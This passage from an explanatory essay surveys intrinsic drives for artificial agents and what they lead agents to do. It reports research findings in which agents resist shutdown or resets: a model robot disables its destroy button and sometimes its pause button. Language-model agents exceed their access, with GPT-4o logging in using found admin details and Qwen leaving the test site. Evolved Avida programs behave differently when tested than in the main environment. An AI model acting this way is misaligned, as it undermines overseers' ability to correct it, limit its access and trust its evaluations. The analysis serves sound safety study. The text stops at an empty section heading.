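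In a deterministic world, knowing the actions removes all uncertainty, so the second term is zero and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different perceptions the agent can bring about. An agent that senses only its location and can reach 8 cells has an empowerment of 3 bits. If it can reach only 1 cell, its empowerment is 0. Every doubling adds one bit, so going from 512 cells to 1,024 adds as much empowerment as going from 8 to 16. Each further option therefore increases empowerment, but by less than the one before.

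An agent gains no empowerment from varied outcomes it can't influence. Suppose it has 8 actions, but a strong wind drops it in one of 8 cells at random whatever it does. All eight outcomes still occur, so H(S) is 3 bits, but knowing the action doesn't help predict the cell, so H(S | A) is also 3 bits and empowerment is 0. If the action determines which pair of cells the agent lands in, and the wind only affects which of the two it is, H(S | A) falls to 1 bit and empowerment is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid chaos, and it can score highly in a familiar place where a curious agent would have nothing left to learn.

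The agent is rewarded only for control it can perceive. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe the rewarded quantity as the options "available and visible to the organism". The designer therefore decides what the agent will try to control by choosing what its sensors register.

### Three bodies in a block world

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) tested whether this drive alone would make an agent rebuild its surroundings. Their world, loosely modelled on Minecraft, was 3 blocks wide, 3 deep and 8 high. Earth filled the lowest five levels, and the agent started in the middle of the sixth. The agent could carry one block at a time and had twelve actions: moving in any of four directions, taking or placing a block on any of six sides, destroying the block it carried, and doing nothing.

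On every turn, the program controlling the agent went through four steps:

1. It worked out, from the exact rules of the world, what each of the twelve actions would lead to.
2. From each of the twelve results, it tried 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions.
3. It counted the different locations in which those sequences left the agent.
4. It took the action with the highest count, choosing at random between ties.

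Trying every sequence would have meant 12¹⁵, or about 15 quadrillion, for each result. Because the program counted only locations, the drive amounted to a drive for mobility, with a ceiling of log₂ 72, or 6.2 bits. The ceiling would be far higher for an agent that registered everything along the way. *Goal Revelation* puts it at the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of actions, which here would be 54 bits. (*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses this version to compare empowerment with the ability to reach goals.)

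Salge and colleagues gave the same program three different bodies and let each run for 1,000 turns. The climbing agent could step up one block at a time. It dug down, then used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels, and its estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700. The flying agent could move up and down freely, so blocks were only obstacles to it. It cleared out the central column but often left the corners standing, because removing them would have gained it too little to justify leaving the middle. The non-climbing agent mostly stayed put because it couldn't get out of any hole it dug. Its score still included underground places that it could reach once but not return from. A variant called sustainable empowerment excludes such places.

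The staircases came from the agent's drive rather than from random digging. In an earlier version with a slightly taller world, Salge and Polani (2013), in *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation*, compared the empowered agent with one that acted at random. After about 100 steps, the empowered agent had built a stair-like structure, while the random agent had left the blocks almost as they were. Salge and Polani also point out that a second agent of the same kind would benefit from the stairs if it replaced the first. The stairs meet the test for environment control because they last and make later movement easier.

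The 2014 experiments also estimated how much empowerment each rebuilt world would offer an agent with a different body. The climber's finished world offered less to the flyer and the non-climber than to the climber. During construction it had sometimes suited the flyer well, but only by accident. The flyer's world suited neither of the others. The non-climber's almost untouched world offered more to the other two than to the non-climber itself, though less than the worlds they had built for themselves. Salge and Polani had hoped that empowered agents might jointly improve their world, like insects building a hive. That looks plausible for agents with the same abilities. When abilities differ, an agent can obstruct others by improving the world for itself, even though nothing in the drive is hostile.

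### Why death scores zero

Two further experiments added lava, which kills an agent that stands next to it. A dead agent's move commands have no effect, so all 1,000 sampled sequences end in the same location and the agent scores log 1, which is 0. Any living agent that can reach at least two locations scores higher, so nobody had to add a penalty for dying.

In the first of these worlds, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the land. Within 50 turns, the agent typically took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed. The program only chose the next action with the highest score at each turn, though the result looks like a plan to reach the other side. Holding a block near the stream made more locations reachable than standing there without one, and placing the block made even more reachable.

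In the second world, lava spread from the opposite corner every five turns. At first it barely affected the agent, whose twelve actions all scored between 55 and 65 locations. As the lava came closer, more of the sampled sequences ended early and the agent changed its behaviour. Most often it put down a block and stood on it. In other trials it dug a cave and sealed the entrance, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. The agent never touched the lava in about 50 trials. This is better evidence of self-preservation than recharging is, because the same drive produced several different defences, including some that no simple reflex would produce.

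The formula doesn't distinguish lava from a locked box, a cut motor cable or an off switch. Salge and colleagues did not include an off switch, but any stop that outlasts the 15 steps would also score zero. A pause of 5 steps would only lower the score. Because information is never negative, no situation scores worse than being switched off. An empowerment-seeking agent therefore never does better by ending its existence, as an agent penalized for unmet needs may.

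The agent will still risk death if doing so opens up enough options. Suppose one action is certain to lead to a place with 16 reachable locations, worth 4 bits, and another leads to a place with 64, worth 6 bits, but carries a 1-in-6 chance of death. The second action has an expected score of 5 bits, so the agent chooses it. Gallow's distinction between keeping options open and protecting oneself therefore applies even to an agent built to keep its options open.

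### From exact models to learned skills

These worlds were tiny, with at most 168 locations, and nothing in them happened by chance. The program had a perfect model of the rules and never learned anything. Salge and colleagues explain that an agent with an imperfect model may mistake an unexplored area for a noisy one and avoid a place that would have given it more options.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removed several of these limits with agents that learn by trial and error. The method trains a set of skills, each a different way of behaving, and a classifier that predicts from the outcome which skill the agent was using. If the classifier can tell 8 equally likely skills apart without mistakes, the agent has at least 3 bits of influence from that starting point. A second learner receives this estimate of influence as its reward, so it learns to go where many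 distinguishable skills are available.

Ji and colleagues ran the method in a fast version of Crafter, the survival game in which agents with bodily needs had learned to build shelters. After a billion steps, the agents reached 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without external rewards. They collected wood and saplings, made a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training, some walled themselves in with plants and tables when enemies came, and they learned to dodge or kill zombies. Agents rewarded simply for each step they stayed alive learned only to survive.

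The collecting is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ji and colleagues counted only changes in the agent's inventory toward empowerment, which was bound to make materials valuable. Without this restriction, the agent would also have been rewarded for control over its own health, including the ability to lower it. The agent also wasn't clearly hoarding, since its skills then used the materials for tools and buildings. Fighting and building shelters are stronger evidence because the inventory doesn't record either directly, but they are documented only in example runs.

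In another test, a simulated four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball, and the robot's goal depended on what empowerment covered. When empowerment covered all 42 measurements of the robot and the ball, the robot walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there, away from the walls. When empowerment covered only the ball's position, the robot went to the ball.

So far, researchers have used empowerment mainly to measure language-model agents. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimated how much the actions agents actually took affected what happened later. The agents had ordinary tasks, such as finding prices on a shopping site, and in three of four web environments, agents with more influence also did better at their tasks. They weren't rewarded for influence, so the results don't show what an empowerment drive would do to a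 language model.

One environment hid the administrator's login details on another page. In 137 of 182 attempts, GPT-4o found them and logged in. The estimate rose sharply when the model typed valid details but not when it typed invalid ones. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to detect agents that are gaining more access than their operators intended.

The measure was also misleading. In a customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands, and the measure counted the variety of error messages as influence. On a copy of Reddit, the model Qwen left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs, which raised its score even though it failed its tasks. The higher score was wrong as a measure of ability, but it would have been useful as a warning that the model had left the site.

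### Making a person's options the reward

A designer can also use empowerment to make an agent look after someone else's options. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls an agent egoistic if it maximises its own empowerment and altruistic if it maximises another's. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed maximising a person's empowerment as a way to help them without having to guess what they want. An assistant that increases a person's control over their surroundings should be useful for almost any goal that person has.

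An assistant rewarded for keeping a person's options open can also get in the way of goals that narrow them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of having a child, which leaves a family fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that counted only options would have a reason to discourage having one. Changing one sign in the objective would also make the assistant reduce people's control.

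Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied a modest form of this idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained coding assistants to write the predictable part of a program and then stop. They cut existing code at a random point and had a language model judge how likely the following text was. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold, which was 1 in 16 in the version they tested on people. A longer continuation would be less predictable, so the assistant leaves the rest to the programmer.

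In a blind study with 18 participants, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained one limited to short suggestions. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% for the other, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, so participants may have preferred it partly because it interrupted them less. The training used predictability as a stand-in for programmers' options and never measured whether they had more options afterwards. Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would be a general power-seeking agent, but argue that their method doesn't carry this risk, which seems right because their system only learns when to stop typing.

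Helping one person can harm another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Then they compared the bystander's influence over the next three steps with what it was when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less influence with the trained assistant.

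| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In others it left the bystander trapped in a corner behind a box, because the user never needed to go there. An assistant shuffling boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander, so part of the measured harm is a failure to help. The freezing is harder to excuse in that way. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant's calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

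One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) argue that channel capacity is the wrong measure of a person's power because it ignores human error and has no connection to goals. They instead square the person's chance of achieving each goal they might have, add up the squares and take the logarithm. Suppose someone choosing from a menu is 7.4 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. Their power is then 0.6 bits with 2 options, 1.1 bits with 6 and 0.6 bits again with 20. Channel capacity would rise from 1 bit with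 2 options to 4.3 bits with 20, and an assistant maximising it would offer as long a menu as possible.

Heitzig and Potham also combine people's power in a way that protects those who have least. With one choice of settings, if four people have 1 bit of power each, no gain for three of them can make up for the fourth losing theirs. If they simply added up everyone's power, a large enough gain for the user would outweigh any loss to the bystander.

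Self-preservation appears in this case too. Heitzig and Potham analysed a robot that can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings of their model, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It also disables the pause button if it expects people to press it too often, or if they would lose too much power while it was paused. This result comes from a small mathematical model, not a trained agent. In the model, the robot has more reason to stop people from pausing it when it is more useful to them, which is the opposite of what an operator might expect.

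## Curiosity and the avoidance of surprise

An empowerment-seeking agent can stay in a place it knows completely, as long as its actions make a large difference there. Two other drives depend on how familiar the agent's experience is. A curious agent gets reward when events differ from its predictions, and a surprise-avoiding agent gets it when its situation resembles earlier ones.

### One step of each drive

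Both rewards measure surprise as −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's own model assigned to what happened next. Surprise is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p falls.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, paid agents for surprise directly:

r = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

In practice, the reward was the squared error between predicted and actual *features*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the screen image. Suppose an agent moves left, its model predicts the features (0.5, 0.2), and the result is (0.9, 0.5). The reward is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. After some practice, the model predicts (0.8, 0.4) for the same move and the reward falls to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so the agent gets more reward by trying something else.

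Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", reversed the sign:

r = log p(new state | states so far in this episode)

For the falling-block game Tetris, the agent's model records how often each square of the board has been full. Suppose the board has 40 squares, and each was full in 1 of the first 10 states. An empty square then adds log 0.9 = −0.11 to the agent's reward, and a full one adds log 0.1 = −2.30. An empty board therefore gives a total reward of −4.2, while a board with three full squares gives −10.8. If a square is full in the next state, the model updates its frequency to 2 in 11, so filling it again adds −1.70 instead of −2.30. The agent can raise its reward by returning to familiar states, or by staying in a new state until it becomes familiar.

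The two drives are not exact opposites, because a curious agent's model keeps learning throughout training, while a SMiRL agent's model usually starts over in each episode. One agent can have both drives, exploring widely over its lifetime while keeping each episode orderly.

### Playing games without a score

Burda and colleagues trained curious agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and a two-player version of Pong. In the main experiments, the agents received neither a score nor a signal that a game had ended, because the end signal can reveal what the game is about. For example, in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent rewarded only for each moment it stays alive scores well.

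Curious agents beat random play in about 70% of the Atari games (the paper gives figures from 67% to 75%). In Breakout, each broken brick makes the remaining pattern harder to predict, so the agent kept breaking bricks and scored points by doing so. In Super Mario Bros., with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

The agents also learned to stay alive. They received no signal that a game had ended, so to them death was just a return to the start, which they had seen many times and could predict well. Dying therefore earned little curiosity reward. Survival was an instrumental goal here, but a fragile one, because the same drive would have favoured dying if it had led to an unexplored level.

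An observer could easily mistake a curious agent's goal in Pong. The agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off, so it was keeping the ball in play rather than trying to win. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that they hit a limit in the game's software. The screen began to cycle through random colours, and the agents' play collapsed.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity does well in games because designers reward progress with new sights. That seems right, and it limits what the scores show about other environments. Even in some Atari games, such as Ice Hockey, a curious agent did worse than random play.

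### The noisy television

Some things stay surprising however long an agent studies them. If a television switches at random among 8 equally likely channels, even a perfect model gives each channel a probability of 1/8, so the agent earns 3 bits of surprise from every button press. It earns only about 0.01 bits from a corridor that its model predicts with 99% confidence.

Burda and colleagues built this trap in a maze of nine rooms, where the agent started in the room furthest from a goal worth one point. The agent never found the goal without a curiosity reward, but with one it usually learned to reach the goal every time. Adding a television and an action that changed the channel slowed learning drastically, although some agents did reach the goal consistently after much longer training. Because the agent could change the channel itself, it could generate curiosity reward at any time without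 learning anything. The same permanent prediction error arises without real randomness when a model is too weak to predict a complicated scene or lacks information about what causes it.

The usual remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the amount by which predictions improve. In one version, which Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, tested on a simulated fruit fly, the program keeps an older copy of the model and compares the two:

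r = error of the old model − error of the new model

With made-up errors, the two kinds of curiosity rank three places differently.

| Place | Old error | New error | Reward for prediction error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Half-explored room | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Random television | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error will go to a television whose picture it can't predict, whereas one rewarded for improving its predictions will go to a half-explored room. *Novelty or Surprise?* uses a screen of white noise to draw a similar distinction, between how improbable an observation is and how much it changes the viewer's beliefs.

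A drive for learning progress gives the agent no direction once it has learned everything it can. The drive also responds the same way to noise as to a subject that is still too hard for the model, since neither produces any improvement.

### Order in an unstable world

An agent that avoids surprise will stay away from a television showing random images. Berseth and colleagues argued that such an agent would learn useful behaviour in environments that become disordered on their own, and they chose environments of this kind for their tests.

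In Tetris, played on a small board with three-square pieces, the surprise-minimising agent learned to play almost perfectly, with no deaths. It did as well as an agent explicitly penalised for losing. Full rows vanish, so clearing them kept the board looking the same. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse.

In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated two-legged robot that started sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground, and on a narrow pedestal it kept its balance while objects hit it. Novelty-seeking robots jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal.

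Some of this behaviour changes the agent's surroundings as well as its position in them. In the Atari game Assault, the agent hid on the left of the screen but also became good at shooting enemy ships. In Carnival, it reduced the number of moving objects. Clearing a Tetris row makes the next states easier to keep orderly, so it meets the test for environment control. The agents had nothing to stockpile, so the experiments did not test hoarding.

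Each drive teaches an agent most in environments that tend to have the opposite effect. To measure the environment's influence, Berseth and colleagues compared the disorder (entropy) of the states visited under each drive with that under random play. In Tetris, SMiRL lowered entropy by 11.9, while novelty-seeking raised it by only 1.5 because the game already produces disorder. In the maze game Berzerk, SMiRL lowered it by 2.9, while novelty-seeking raised it by 17.2.

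The agent could also accept surprise early on to reduce it later, though this sometimes took a little curiosity. In a maze with pursuing enemies, it had to search for doors that moved between episodes before it could enter a room where the enemies couldn't follow. With SMiRL alone, the agent did not explore enough to find the room, but it succeeded when the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places.

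People can redirect the drive to avoid surprise by changing what counts as familiar. Before play began, Berseth and colleagues filled the model's memory with pictures of a Tetris board in a box or checkerboard pattern, and the agent arranged its pieces to match. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added the surprise-minimizing (SMiRL) reward, with a weight of 0.12, to the ordinary objective of an agent that managed energy use, and consumption became steadier.

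### The same restart, opposite effects

Both drives produced agents that stayed alive, but the surprise-avoiding agents needed further intervention because they sought the familiar starting screen that curious agents avoid. In the Doom scenarios, SMiRL agents at first learned to end each episode as soon as possible because this returned them to a similar starting state. In Tetris, they could lose quickly by stacking every piece in one tower.

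The researchers therefore removed these ways of ending an episode. They made the Doom player invulnerable during training, and they let a Tetris episode continue, with its memory intact, after the board had filled up and reset. The agent had to learn to clear rows only after this change, so it avoided deaths in Tetris partly because of the drive and partly because of this rule. The robot is better evidence for the effect of the drive alone, because it learned to avoid falling on the cliff and the pedestal even when episodes had a fixed length.

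Neither study included a permanent shutdown, but the reward formulas indicate how one would compare with continuing to run. Like empowerment, a squared prediction error is never negative, so a shutdown worth 0 can't be better than continuing. The reward in the Tetris version of SMiRL is never positive, so there shutdown can't be worse. For the robot, Berseth and colleagues modelled each measurement with a bell curve, so the reward can be positive or negative. A measurement that stays within a narrow range (a standard deviation of 0.1) contributes at most 2.3 per step, whereas one that varies widely (a standard deviation of 2) contributes at most −0.7. The robot would therefore have reason to resist shutdown once it had made its world steady, and to prefer shutdown if it could not.

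An operator who resets an agent to a familiar state would punish it if it is curious and reward it if it avoids surprise. A curious agent may therefore learn to prevent resets, and a surprise-avoiding agent may learn to cause them.

### The dark room

According to the free-energy principle, associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, living things act to keep surprise low (strictly, they minimise *free energy*, an upper bound on surprise). One objection, from a debate about brains, is that an agent whose only aim is to avoid surprise should apparently find the nearest dark, silent room and stay there, whereas animals play and explore.

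*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is a conversation about this problem. Thornton presents a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often raw sensations occur, the free-energy principle predicts that every agent will seek out a dark room. If it depends on whatever interpretation the agent happens to have, the principle can fit any behaviour and seems true by definition. Friston replies that surprise always depends on a model, and that an animal's body and brain are part of its model. An animal adapted to a rich environment finds a dark room surprising and leaves, while cave-dwelling species expect darkness and stay.

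This reply doesn't work for a standard SMiRL agent, because it begins each episode with no expectations. After enough time in the dark it would expect darkness, and an unchanging scene earns close to the highest reward the Tetris formula allows. Berseth and colleagues concede that their agent may find a trivial solution in a static world, but they argue that real environments are rarely static, because weather, other agents and accidents keep disturbing them. They illustrate this with a drawing of a robot that builds a shelter against changing weather. The closest case in their experiments is the room that the enemies couldn't enter. But that room is also a kind of dark room, although the agent has to work to reach it. An unstable world makes the agent learn skills before it can hide, which doesn't fully answer the objection.

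Active inference, the theory of action built on the free-energy principle, offers a second reply. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent which minimises surprise over a long period has to explore now to predict better later. Such an agent minimises *expected free energy*, which *Scaling active inference* (2019) splits into two parts. Expected free energy is lower when the expected observations better match the agent's built-in preferences, and when the agent expects to learn more.

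Suppose a dark room scores 1 for preference and 0 for learning, while a corridor scores 0 for preference and 2 for learning. The corridor has the higher total, so the agent goes there. Once it has explored the corridor, the learning score falls to 0 and the agent returns to the dark room. Curiosity keeps the agent out of the room only while there is something new to learn.

Exploration also depends on how the designer sets up the agent. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an artificial agent whose preferences favoured transitions it could already predict. Under the conventional formula, it would have stayed in its least surprising region. Changing a scaling parameter made the agent choose actions likely to improve its model.

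The other solution relies on the agent's preferences. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, propose that animals make "optimistic predictions", for instance that their blood sugar will be adequate even during a famine. Hunger then counts as a prediction error, and the animal corrects it by finding food. For an artificial agent, such a prediction amounts to a homeostatic set point.

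Sun and Firestone, the psychologists whose revival of the objection prompted both replies, answered them in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. They imagine a "Homeostatic Room" where an intravenous drip and a thermostat would meet every bodily prediction, and they doubt that people would stay. The theory could explain why people would leave by adding that they also predict friends and hikes, but those predictions would be desires under another name. Sun and Firestone also ask whether an agent is supposed to minimise surprise over a day, a lifetime or the history of its species. The dispute about brains continues, and Godfrey-Smith (2026) doubts that the framework is a promising basis for a biological view of the mind.

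Sun and Firestone's points seem strong as criticism of a theory of human motivation. They matter less for machines, because a designer can choose the preferences and the time span. But then those choices, rather than surprise avoidance itself, determine whether the agent leaves the room.

### Twenty drives in one body

In October 2026, Kutscher and colleagues tested how much the choice of drive matters by training the same simulated fruit fly with 20 different intrinsic rewards. Every version had the same body, network and budget of 50 million decisions. The agent trained in arenas with smells and obstacles, choosing ten times a second among walking forward, four kinds of turn, stopping and grooming. The researchers then fixed it in place on a virtual ball for nine 30-minute runs in darkness, to match an earlier experiment with nine real flies.

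| Drive or comparison | Left turns | Right turns |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (ICM) | 0 | 14,997 |
| Novelty of the current observation (RND) | 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 10,320 | 295 |
| Increase in empowerment | 0 | 134,808 |
| Distinguishable skills (DIAYN) | 894 | 785 |
| Untrained network | 194 | 183 |
| Real flies | 1,362 | 2,424 |

Nine of the 20 drives produced agents that never turned or turned in only one direction. DIAYN came closest to the flies. Like the empowerment method tested in Crafter, it rewards skills that a classifier can tell apart, here 50 of them. Each of DIAYN's nine runs used one skill throughout, and the skills differed about as much in their preference for left or right as individual flies do. One real fly turned left 140 times and right twice, while another turned right 543 times and left 27 times.

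Kutscher and colleagues also found that DIAYN's internal activity predicted the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead with 82% accuracy, compared with 67% for activity in one region of the flies' brains. They treat this as a sign of similar internal organisation. However, the agent's raw sensory input about its own posture and movement predicted its turns with 79% accuracy, so most of the predictive accuracy didn't require anything like a plan.

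The comparison shows that the drive can change behaviour greatly even when everything else stays the same, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of any particular drive. Kutscher and colleagues trained each agent only once, so an agent from another run might have turned the other way. An agent they trained on an ordinary task, finding the source of a smell, also turned only right in the test. None of the 20 drives rewarded the avoidance of surprise, and nothing in the test could end or damage the agent. In a dark and featureless test like this one, a SMiRL agent might well have stood still.

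## Programs and simulated cells shaped by selection

Hunger, empowerment and curiosity are signals that a designer writes into an agent. Designers can also leave the signal out and rely on selection pressure, which works on anything that makes varying copies of itself, including machine code and, more recently, populations of language-model agents. In the more usual method, the experimenter writes a *fitness function*, which scores each candidate, and breeds from those with the best scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, compares this method to horse breeding. Without a fitness function, programs compete for memory and processor time, and the ones that reproduce remain.

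### When it is fair to speak of goals

Selection can change how a population of programs copies itself without any single program pursuing reproduction as a goal, though each program looks as if it does. Suppose an experimenter blocks a program's usual way of copying itself, the program dies out, and a thousand generations later a mutant that copies differently fills the memory. The population changed because only the mutant left descendants, not because any program adjusted its behavior to keep reproducing.

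*A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) describes fifty populations of simulated creatures evolving over 60,000 generations. It presents the scientist who designed their world as the one who set the goals for survival, then raises the question of what a system needs in order to have goals at all. *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* (Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues, 2023) takes its answer from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. By this definition, a system has a goal if it can expend effort to get closer to a set point, even if it has no self-awareness.

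*How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) treats fast reproduction as the overall goal of any evolving agent. A goal such as moving quickly is a sub-goal, which agents can abandon if something else makes them reproduce faster. The paper concludes that the overall goal is unlikely to be aligned with human goals because it is independent of them. The warning seems sound, but "overall goal" here describes which agents will remain, and an individual may pursue only the sub-goal. A creature that evolved to move quickly could keep doing so long after speed had stopped helping it to reproduce.

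### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Ray (1991) described Tierra, a simulated computer filled with programs that only copy themselves. Ray simulated the machine partly for safety, because programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses that are hard to eradicate. Random changes also nearly always break ordinary machine code, so Ray designed a language of 32 instructions that tolerates them better.

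Ray wrote the first program, the *ancestor*, by hand. It is 80 instructions long and works in four stages:

1. It finds the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts their positions to get its length.
2. It reserves a block of memory of that length for a daughter program.
3. It runs its copy procedure, which copies the whole program into the block one instruction at a time.
4. It divides, which gives the daughter a processor of its own.

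The first replication takes 839 steps. Later ones take 813, because the ancestor doesn't measure itself again.

The memory holds 60,000 instructions. A program can write only to its own block and its daughter's, but it can read and run code anywhere. Programs take turns running in a circular queue. When the memory is 80% full, a routine called the *reaper* starts removing programs from the top of a second queue. New programs join this queue at the bottom, and an error usually moves a program up one place, so old and faulty programs tend to be removed first. The system also flips random bits, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so daughters sometimes differ from their parents.

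The ancestor's descendants, by then numbering about 375, filled the memory after about 400,000 instructions. Ray's laptop executed 12 million instructions an hour, so this took about two minutes. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, well under an hour into a run.

A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copy procedure and 1110 marks the end of the program. If a mutation turns 1100 into 1110, the program finds its end marker too early and measures its length as 45 instead of 80. Its daughters have 45 instructions and no copy procedure, so they can't reproduce alone. But when a daughter calls the missing procedure, the system searches nearby memory, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away, and runs a neighbour's copy procedure. The neighbour loses nothing directly, but it now has a competitor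 with less to copy. If hosts become scarce, the parasites' calls fail, the errors move the parasites up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover.

Later, 79-instruction programs evolved that resisted these parasites, and then a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could survive alongside those programs. Other hosts, which Ray called *hyper-parasites*, captured the parasites' processor time. One of them was 80 instructions long and differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copy procedure, control passes to the hyper-parasite's code instead of returning to the parasite. That code replaces the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's, and the parasite's processor then makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

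Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. In the nearly uniform populations that followed, 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only next to similar programs. 27-instruction cheats then evolved that sat between these programs and captured control as it passed from one to the other.

The hyper-parasite meets the test for environment control, since it makes a lasting change to another program and gains copies as a result. It doesn't meet the test for self-preservation, because its behaviour doesn't depend on whether the threat is present. It measures itself again after every replication, even when no parasite is running its code. Ray didn't program the parasites or the defences, but he did write the rule that let programs run each other's code.

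Another of Ray's settings determined how a program's processor time depended on its length. If a program of length L gets time in proportion to L^k, and copying it takes time in proportion to L, its rate of copying is proportional to L^(k − 1). With k = 0, a 40-instruction program copies itself twice as fast as an 80-instruction one. With k = 1 they are equal, and with k = 2 the longer program is twice as fast. When Ray favoured short programs, small parasites flourished. When he favoured long ones, programs grew, in one run past 23,000 instructions, nearly 300 times the length of the ancestor. These long programs held far more memory than copying requires, which resembles hoarding, except that the extra memory brought them processor time immediately and wasn't a reserve against a shortage.

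Long life mattered only if it led to more copies. Just after the memory filled up, most programs reproduced once before the reaper removed them. Two whole populations also died out, soon after their typical program length rose from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate, and long programs are hard to copy accurately. With one error per 1,000 instructions, 92% of the copies of an 80-instruction program are perfect, compared with 25% for a 1,400-instruction program. The longer programs had presumably spread because they outcompeted others at the time, and nothing in the process selected for the population's survival.

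### The replication test in Avida

Avida, a later system, gives programs extra processor time for carrying out small computing tasks. Lehman and colleagues report that Charles Ofria, one of its developers, tried to keep its programs, or "organisms", from replicating faster.

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to separate their resistance to harmful mutations from any gain in replication speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it replicated. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed level at first, but then began to rise.

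Ofria discovered that the test always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment. Ofria changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication.

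Arithmetic shows why this worked. An organism that performs a task with probability q survives the test with probability 1 − q and then benefits from the task a fraction q of the time, so its expected benefit is proportional to q(1 − q). This is zero for an organism that always performs the task, because the test removes it, and for one that never does. It is highest at q = 1/2. The remedy that finally succeeded was to track replication rates along each lineage and, during the experiment, delete any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

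None of this requires an organism to intend to deceive, or to represent the test, the experimenter or the reason for stopping. Suppose 1,000 mutations arise that speed up replication, and one of them also happens to make the organism stop on the test inputs. The test deletes the other 999 mutants. If the survivor's line grows 10% faster per generation than the rest, it can go from one organism in 10,000 to half the population in about 100 generations.

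An organism with the goal of evading tests would also adjust when the test changed. Stopping on one set of inputs doesn't help in a test with different inputs, and organisms that could pass the new test appeared only after further evolution. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the episode shows that such evasion can evolve but not how often it does. Still, anyone who uses a test to decide which variants survive is also selecting for variants that behave differently in the test. Ofria's final remedy avoided this by not relying on a separate test.

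### Self-copying programs from random ones

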